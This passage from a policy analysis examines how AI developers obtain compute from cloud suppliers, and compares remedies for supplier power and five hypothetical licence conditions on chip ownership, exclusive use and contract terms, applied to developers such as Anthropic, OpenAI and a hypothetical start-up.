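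That protection lasts only as long as the chips are useful, and it doesn't cover growth. A developer that doubles its fleet every year has yet to buy half the chips it will need next year, and the supplier can refuse to sell those, delay them or charge more for them. A renter with contracts lasting several years is in much the same position, because the contracts secure only its current chips.

Buying chips would also leave developers with fewer alternatives. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and in early 2025 the FTC reported that customers could use them only through those companies' clouds. Google's TPUs have since become available through Broadcom, but a developer that buys them still depends on a rival's designs. If Amazon kept renting out its Trainium chips but not selling them, an ownership condition would stop Anthropic from counting chips on which it expects to spend at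 least $110 billion. More developers would then have to buy from Nvidia, whose CUDA software already makes it costly to switch to another company's chips.

A stronger argument for ownership is that it keeps rivals out of a developer's daily operations. A company that runs its own machines doesn't have to tell a competitor when they are busy or wait for the competitor's technicians to repair them. Yet Anthropic gets most of this benefit from racks without owning them. It leases them from a financing company that has no AI laboratory and places them in other companies' buildings. A regulator concerned about rivals could ask who operates the machines and what else that company does, without requiring the developer to buy them.

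### Remedies that don't require ownership

Legislators could deal with supplier power directly. The four main remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | If a supplier refuses chips | If prices rise | If a supplier exploits a customer's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination duty | Helps if a regulator can check how the supplier divides its chips | Stops favouritism, but not high prices for everyone | Helps only with a separate ban |
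| Separation of clouds from AI laboratories | Removes the motive to favour an in-house laboratory | Little effect if there are still few suppliers | Removes most of the motive |
| Switching rights | Helps only if another supplier has spare chips | Helps when chips are plentiful | Lets the customer leave afterwards |
| Public compute | Helps small developers | Helps small developers | Helps if the operator builds no competing models |

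A non-discrimination duty sounds simple, but it is difficult to apply when there aren't enough chips. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 to allocate. Its own laboratory asks for 80,000, an outside developer also asks for 80,000, and smaller customers ask for 40,000. If the company divides the chips in proportion to the requests, the laboratory and the developer get 40,000 each. Now suppose the laboratory doubles its request:

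Laboratory: 100,000 × 160,000 ÷ 280,000 ≈ 57,000

Outside developer: 100,000 × 80,000 ÷ 280,000 ≈ 29,000

The laboratory can cheaply exaggerate how much compute it needs because any fee it pays goes to its own parent, whereas an outside developer may have to pay for chips it doesn't need. The regulator would have to check the laboratory's real requirements, the kind of continuing supervision that the Supreme Court in *Trinko* thought courts should avoid. A specialised authority could do this better than a judge, but it would still be difficult.

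The duty could also reduce construction. Cloud companies have built many sites because one customer promised to use them, and they will be less willing to build if they must offer part of the capacity to others. A sensible rule would leave existing contracts alone and apply only to chips that a cloud company already offers to the public. It should also allow genuine discounts for long commitments, or it could raise costs for the independent developers it is meant to protect.

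Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories, as Representative Jayapal's framework would, removes the conflict of interest instead of supervising it. It would also stop cloud companies from funding the developers they supply. By investing in Anthropic, Amazon and Google helped create a strong competitor to their own laboratories, one that might have grown more slowly without them. Separation also wouldn't increase the supply of chips, and an independent cloud company could still charge high prices in a shortage. A less drastic option is to keep the cloud and model-building teams separate within the company, ban them from sharing customer information, and require outside audits.

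Switching rights have received the most attention from European regulators, but the usual ones do little for a frontier developer. Take a developer with 10 million gigabytes of training data, and suppose its supplier charges an egress fee of $0.05 per gigabyte:

10,000,000 × $0.05 = $500,000

At $5 an hour each, 16,000 H100s cost $80,000 an hour, so the fee equals about six hours' rent. Waiving it would help but would rarely decide where the developer trained its models. Software is a bigger obstacle to switching clouds. The FTC found signs that OpenAI was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership in 2019. AI programming tools may shorten such moves, as the CMA expects, but the new supplier would still need enough spare chips.

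A right to sublet would probably be more useful. A developer with a long take-or-pay contract could leave a bad supplier without paying twice by renting out its unused chips. This would burden the supplier less than a right to cancel, because the supplier would still be paid. The supplier would need the right to reject a subtenant for security or export-control reasons.

Public compute is the only one of the four remedies that adds capacity, although public buyers compete for the same chips until manufacturers make more. The amount matters a great deal. India gave Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months, and at 40% of their peak rate these could perform:

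4,096 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 180 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a quarter of the American threshold and above the EU's. A government could therefore help a new company train a substantial model without asking it to buy a data centre. It could not support the largest developers in the same way, since Anthropic alone owes its suppliers about $70.7 billion for a single year. Public machines are more useful to start-ups and to researchers who want to test frontier models independently. The largest developers need enforceable limits on what their suppliers can do.

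## Five possible licence conditions, applied to the same developers

A regulator could turn the choice between owned and contracted compute into a licence condition in several ways. This section compares five hypothetical conditions. Nobody is known to have proposed them in this form, and the numbers are illustrative.

1. The applicant, or another company in its group, holds legal title to at least half of the chips it uses, measured in H100-equivalents.
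2. The applicant has exclusive use of at least 16,000 H100-equivalents for at least six months, through ownership or contract.
3. At least 16,000 H100-equivalents are installed, powered and working for the applicant on the day it applies.
4. Every agreement that supplies more than a tenth of the applicant's compute, including any with its parent, requires the supplier to give 180 days' notice, admit the regulator's auditors, stop the machines in an emergency and help the applicant move its work elsewhere.
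5. The applicant meets the regulator's safety requirements and need not show how it gets its compute.

### How six developers would fare

Five of the six applicants are real, and the sixth is a hypothetical start-up that plans to train its first frontier model on 25,000 H100s rented from one cloud company. The rental contract begins when the start-up gets its licence, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice. "Undecided" means the public facts do not settle the answer.

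| Applicant | 1. Owns half | 2. Exclusive use | 3. Running now | 4. Contract terms | 5. Safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fails | Passes | Passes | Undecided | No compute test |
| Anthropic | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | No compute test |
| Google DeepMind | Passes | Undecided | Passes | Undecided | No compute test |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably passes | Undecided | Passes | Undecided | No compute test |
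| SpaceXAI | Probably passes | Undecided | Passes | Undecided | No compute test |
| Start-up | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No compute test |

Anthropic is far from meeting condition 1. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic had spent all of that on H100s at $40,000 each, it would have bought about 12,000, or 1% of what it was using at the end of 2025.

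Meta's laboratory passes less securely than its parent's wealth suggests. Epoch AI estimates that it was using about 892,000 H100-equivalents of Meta's own and 91,000 rented ones at the end of 2025, so Meta owned about 91%. But Meta had also signed cloud contracts worth roughly $7.5 billion a year, most of which had yet to start. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $1.34 an hour, these would supply:

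$7.5 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 640,000 H100-equivalents

If the laboratory got all of that capacity and no more of Meta's own chips, the owned share would fall to 58%. Meta has almost certainly bought more chips since, so it probably still passes.

Condition 2 favours the companies that rent compute. CoreWeave reserves machines for OpenAI, and Anthropic is probably the only large user of an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100-equivalents. No public document stops Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX from taking chips away from its own laboratory, and SpaceX rented out all of Colossus 1 to a competitor. All three parent companies would pass easily if they were the applicants, so a regulator would have to decide whether the applicant is the parent or the laboratory before applying the condition.

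For most developers, condition 4 can't be assessed because few of the contracts are public. Anthropic fails it because SpaceX, which supplies far more than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, can end its contract on 90 days' notice.

### Proving ownership

A legislator might choose condition 1 to make applicants show commitment, or to free them from relying on competitors for compute. Checking compliance would be harder than it sounds, because the same transaction can look like a purchase or a lease.

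In October 2026 SpaceX announced a "master finance lease" for about $40 billion of chips and related equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. Hardwareluxx's *Leasing-Vereinbarung für 40 Milliarden US-Dollar an KI-Hardware* (2026) says that Apollo, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock will buy the hardware and lease it to SpaceX for just over five years. But Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports that Musk called the financing debt for GPU purchases. The investors normally hold title if the deal is a lease, whereas SpaceX does if it is a loan. SpaceX's accounts might not show who holds title, because companies ordinarily record equipment under a finance lease as their own asset.

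A developer could also arrange to hold title to its chips just to pass the test. In 2025 Valor planned a company that would buy chips and lease them to xAI for several years, with an option for xAI to buy them at the end (IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*). A similar deal could transfer title to a shell company in the developer's group on the first day and give the investors a right to take the chips back for a nominal price. The developer would then pass the test, though little else would have changed.

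A sale and leaseback is even simpler. The developer buys the chips, gets its licence, then sells the chips to investors the next week and rents them back. A regulator that checked title only once would miss the sale.

A company that both leases chips and rents them out has another option, because it can choose which ones to count. On Musk's schedule, SpaceX had about 1 million chips near Memphis by the end of October. It had agreed to rent at least 435,000 to Anthropic and Google, leaving up to 565,000 for its own laboratory. Suppose investors hold title to 300,000 of the million, and treat all the chips as equal. If SpaceX assigns its tenants only chips that it owns, the laboratory's owned share is:

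(565,000 − 300,000) ÷ 565,000 ≈ 47%

If SpaceX instead assigns the 300,000 leased chips to its tenants, the laboratory's share is 100%. SpaceX could therefore go from failing to passing by changing only its list of which chips are assigned to whom.

To prevent this, the regulator would need the purchase contracts, loans, leases and buyback options, along with serial numbers showing which chips the applicant uses. It would have to recheck them every year.

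### Proving exclusive use

Condition 2 is meant to ensure that a developer has enough compute to finish at least one large project, and that the regulator knows who is responsible for it. The condition's main weakness is that two applicants could claim the same machines.

A site in West Virginia shows how this might happen. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Nscale's Monarch campus in March 2026 and withdrew in the summer, and Anthropic then leased about 460 MW there, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. If a regulator accepted letters of intent, an old application from Microsoft and a new one from Anthropic could both have included the site, although nobody has suggested that the two companies claimed it at the same time.

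AI developers that also rent out chips could cause a larger error. SpaceX measures its AI business by the power draw of all its installed chips, which was 1.4 GW in June (Heffernan, in *SpaceX*). That measure includes chips its tenants use. If SpaceX listed its whole fleet and each tenant listed the chips it uses, the regulator would count at least 435,000 chips twice.

The regulator could keep one register of chips and buildings for all applicants and ask each supplier to confirm which customer has exclusive use of each. It should also check contracts for clauses that let the supplier use idle machines.

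### A 120-day training run on 90 days' notice

The start-up's contract fails conditions 2 and 4, but its planned training run takes only 120 days. With its 25,000 chips running at 40% of their peak rate, the run would slightly exceed the American threshold:

25,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 120 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

At $5 per chip-hour, the rent is $3 million a day, or $360 million for the run. The table shows what happens if the supplier gives notice after training has begun.

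| Notice arrives | Last day with the chips | Work left unfinished | Rent to finish elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 91 | 29 days, or 24% | $87 million |
| Day 20 | Day 110 | 10 days, or 8% | $30 million |
| Day 60 | Day 150 | None | None |

Notice on day 30 or later does no harm, because the run finishes before the contract ends. If notice comes earlier, the start-up can resume from its latest checkpoint with another supplier. But it would have to find 25,000 connected chips available for 29 days, which is likely to be harder than paying for them.

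It could try to finish early by adding chips. After notice on day 1, it would have 119 days of work to do in 90:

25,000 × 119 ÷ 90 ≈ 33,000 chips

It would need about 8,000 more chips on the same network, from a supplier that had just decided to end the contract. After notice on day 20, it would need only about 2,800 more.

The start-up could also settle for a shorter run. Ninety days is enough time to change the training schedule and finish properly with a somewhat weaker model. A 91-day run would take about 7.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would no longer count as a frontier model under the American laws. Losing the contract would be expensive, but the company would still have a model.

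The minimum notice that protects the whole run is 120 days if nothing goes wrong. If the machines do useful work only 90% of the time, a little below what Meta achieved with Llama 3, the run takes longer:

120 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 133 days

A regulator might round this up to 150 days to allow time for testing and copying the model. A supplier that objected could keep the 90-day term but promise not to give notice in the first 43 days of a run:

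133 − 90 = 43 days

This would protect the run just as well without restricting the supplier at other times, but it would not help if notice came before training started. Condition 4's 180-day notice period would allow the run to finish even if notice came 47 days before training began. Protecting the next model as well would require a long fixed term.

Anthropic faces a similar calculation with SpaceX. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that SpaceX could end the first of their agreements in late April 2027 and another in late June. If Anthropic began a 133-day run on the first group of chips on January 1, it would finish on May 13, about two weeks after SpaceX could end the first agreement. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that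 SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Nobody has reported that either company gave notice.

### Proving that the chips are running

Condition 3 suits an authority that allocates scarce chips or power and wants to avoid giving them to projects that never open. It would have excluded the Denton and New Mexico sites while they had no working chips, regardless of their contracts.

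Condition 3 would also ignore plans that are quite firm, even though it would count in full the chips that Anthropic could lose next April. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on an Ohio campus that SB Energy will own and operate, but the first 800 MW is not due until 2028, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started.

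The regulator would need to set a fixed minimum, such as 16,000 H100-equivalents, instead of a percentage of the fleet. Epoch AI assumes that only about 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025, because new chips take months to install. A rule that 90% must be running would have excluded two of the world's largest owners of compute because they bought chips faster than they could install them.

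A developer could pass on paper by renting a cluster for the week of the inspection. Electricity records covering several months would make this expensive. On Epoch AI's figures an H100 and its share of the other equipment draw about 1,453 watts:

16,000 × 1,453 watts ≈ 23 MW

If the meter showed much less than 23 MW over that period, the regulator would know that most of the chips were idle or missing. The meter couldn't show whose work the chips were doing, or whether it was training. Anthropic uses one pool of compute for everything it does and, according to Tom's Hardware, hasn't said how it divides that pool between training and serving. A regulator that wanted proof of training capacity would need the developer's records of which jobs ran where.

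The start-up suffers most from this condition, because it has to pay rent on 16,000 chips while it waits for a decision. It could use them for small experiments in the meantime, or sublet them if its contract allowed.

### Proving what a contract says

Condition 4 borrows from the terms that EU law requires in banks' technology contracts. It requires notice and help with moving, which protect the developer's work from interruption, and audits and emergency shutdown, which help a safety regulator find out what is happening and stop it.

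A supplier could follow the notice rule and still force its customer out by raising the price. If the start-up's supplier had to give 180 days' notice but could triple the rent immediately, the start-up would owe $9 million a day and might leave without ever being given notice. The regulator would have to read the price terms as carefully as the notice clause. It would also need every amendment and side letter, since a private agreement could waive all the rights in the main contract.

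A bankrupt supplier can't keep its promises, so the regulator would also have to check the supplier's finances or ask for a guarantee from a financially stronger party.

A contract offers less protection when both parties belong to the same corporate group. Alphabet and DeepMind could sign one with every required term, but DeepMind is unlikely to sue its parent to enforce it. A regulator would learn more by asking what Alphabet did with DeepMind's chips the last time Alphabet was short of compute.

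### The best argument for requiring ownership

No one is known to have argued for condition 1, so the case for it has to rest on evidence collected for other purposes. That case is strongest when a supplier is the developer's rival or runs out of money.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If one of them broke its contract to do so, Anthropic could sue, but a court would probably award it money long after it needed the chips. If a cloud company went bankrupt, its chips would normally go towards paying its creditors, whereas a developer that owned chips in the same building could usually take them elsewhere. Musk predicted in October that few of the more than 200 smaller AI cloud companies would survive. He competes with them, which may bias his prediction,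 but lenders had also become more cautious.

The developer's own interest in avoiding these losses may not be enough. If hospitals or banks rely on a model, an interruption hurts people whose losses the developer doesn't bear, so the developer may spend too little on preventing interruptions.

A legislator could answer much of the objection about cost by requiring developers to own only enough chips to keep serving customers. Serving accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Applying that share to the chips it used at the end of 2025, at $40,000 each:

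0.27 × 1.19 million × $40,000 ≈ $13 billion

That is about a tenth of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September. Its fleet has grown since, so the cost would be higher, but the company could probably comply within a few years. This version of the rule is much easier to defend than one that requires half of all chips.

A developer can be protected from a supplier's bankruptcy without owning its chips. The racks that Anthropic leases through Apollo's investors belong to a separate financing company, so if a landlord or operator fails, they should not be among its assets. Owning the racks would also not give Anthropic a working building. Macquarie and GIC, two large investors, will own and fund its new American data centres, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). A rule that kept chips out of reach of the operator's creditors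 would deal with the bankruptcy risk more directly than one requiring the developer to own them.

### The best argument for no supply condition

If the start-up loses its chips on day 91, the start-up and its investors bear the loss. Training a smaller model than planned does not make the public less safe, so a safety licence has no harm to prevent. Developers also have a strong incentive to secure their own supply, and Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to doing so.

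Requiring ownership could make the same machines more expensive. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres but couldn't borrow on competitive terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which cites The Information. Lenders reportedly offered much better terms when Oracle signed the lease. At a campus in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI got the control it cared about without paying extra to own the site. SB Energy is to build and own it, while OpenAI controls how the chips are grouped and the design of the racks, cooling and power.

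Supply conditions would also need constant review, because contracts can change as often as Anthropic's with SpaceX has. If a supplier ended a contract, the developer could lose its licence as well as its access to chips.

The argument is weaker for models that essential services use, where a failure would affect the public immediately. Condition 5 is also easy to satisfy on paper. A developer could publish a safety framework that its staff ignored, or have an affiliate train the model without a licence. The regulator would have to examine test results, interview staff and compare the developer's reports with records of what ran on the machines.

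Those machines may be in another company's building, so a legislator who wanted only safety duties, and no rule on notice periods or ownership, would still need the audit and shutdown terms from condition 4.
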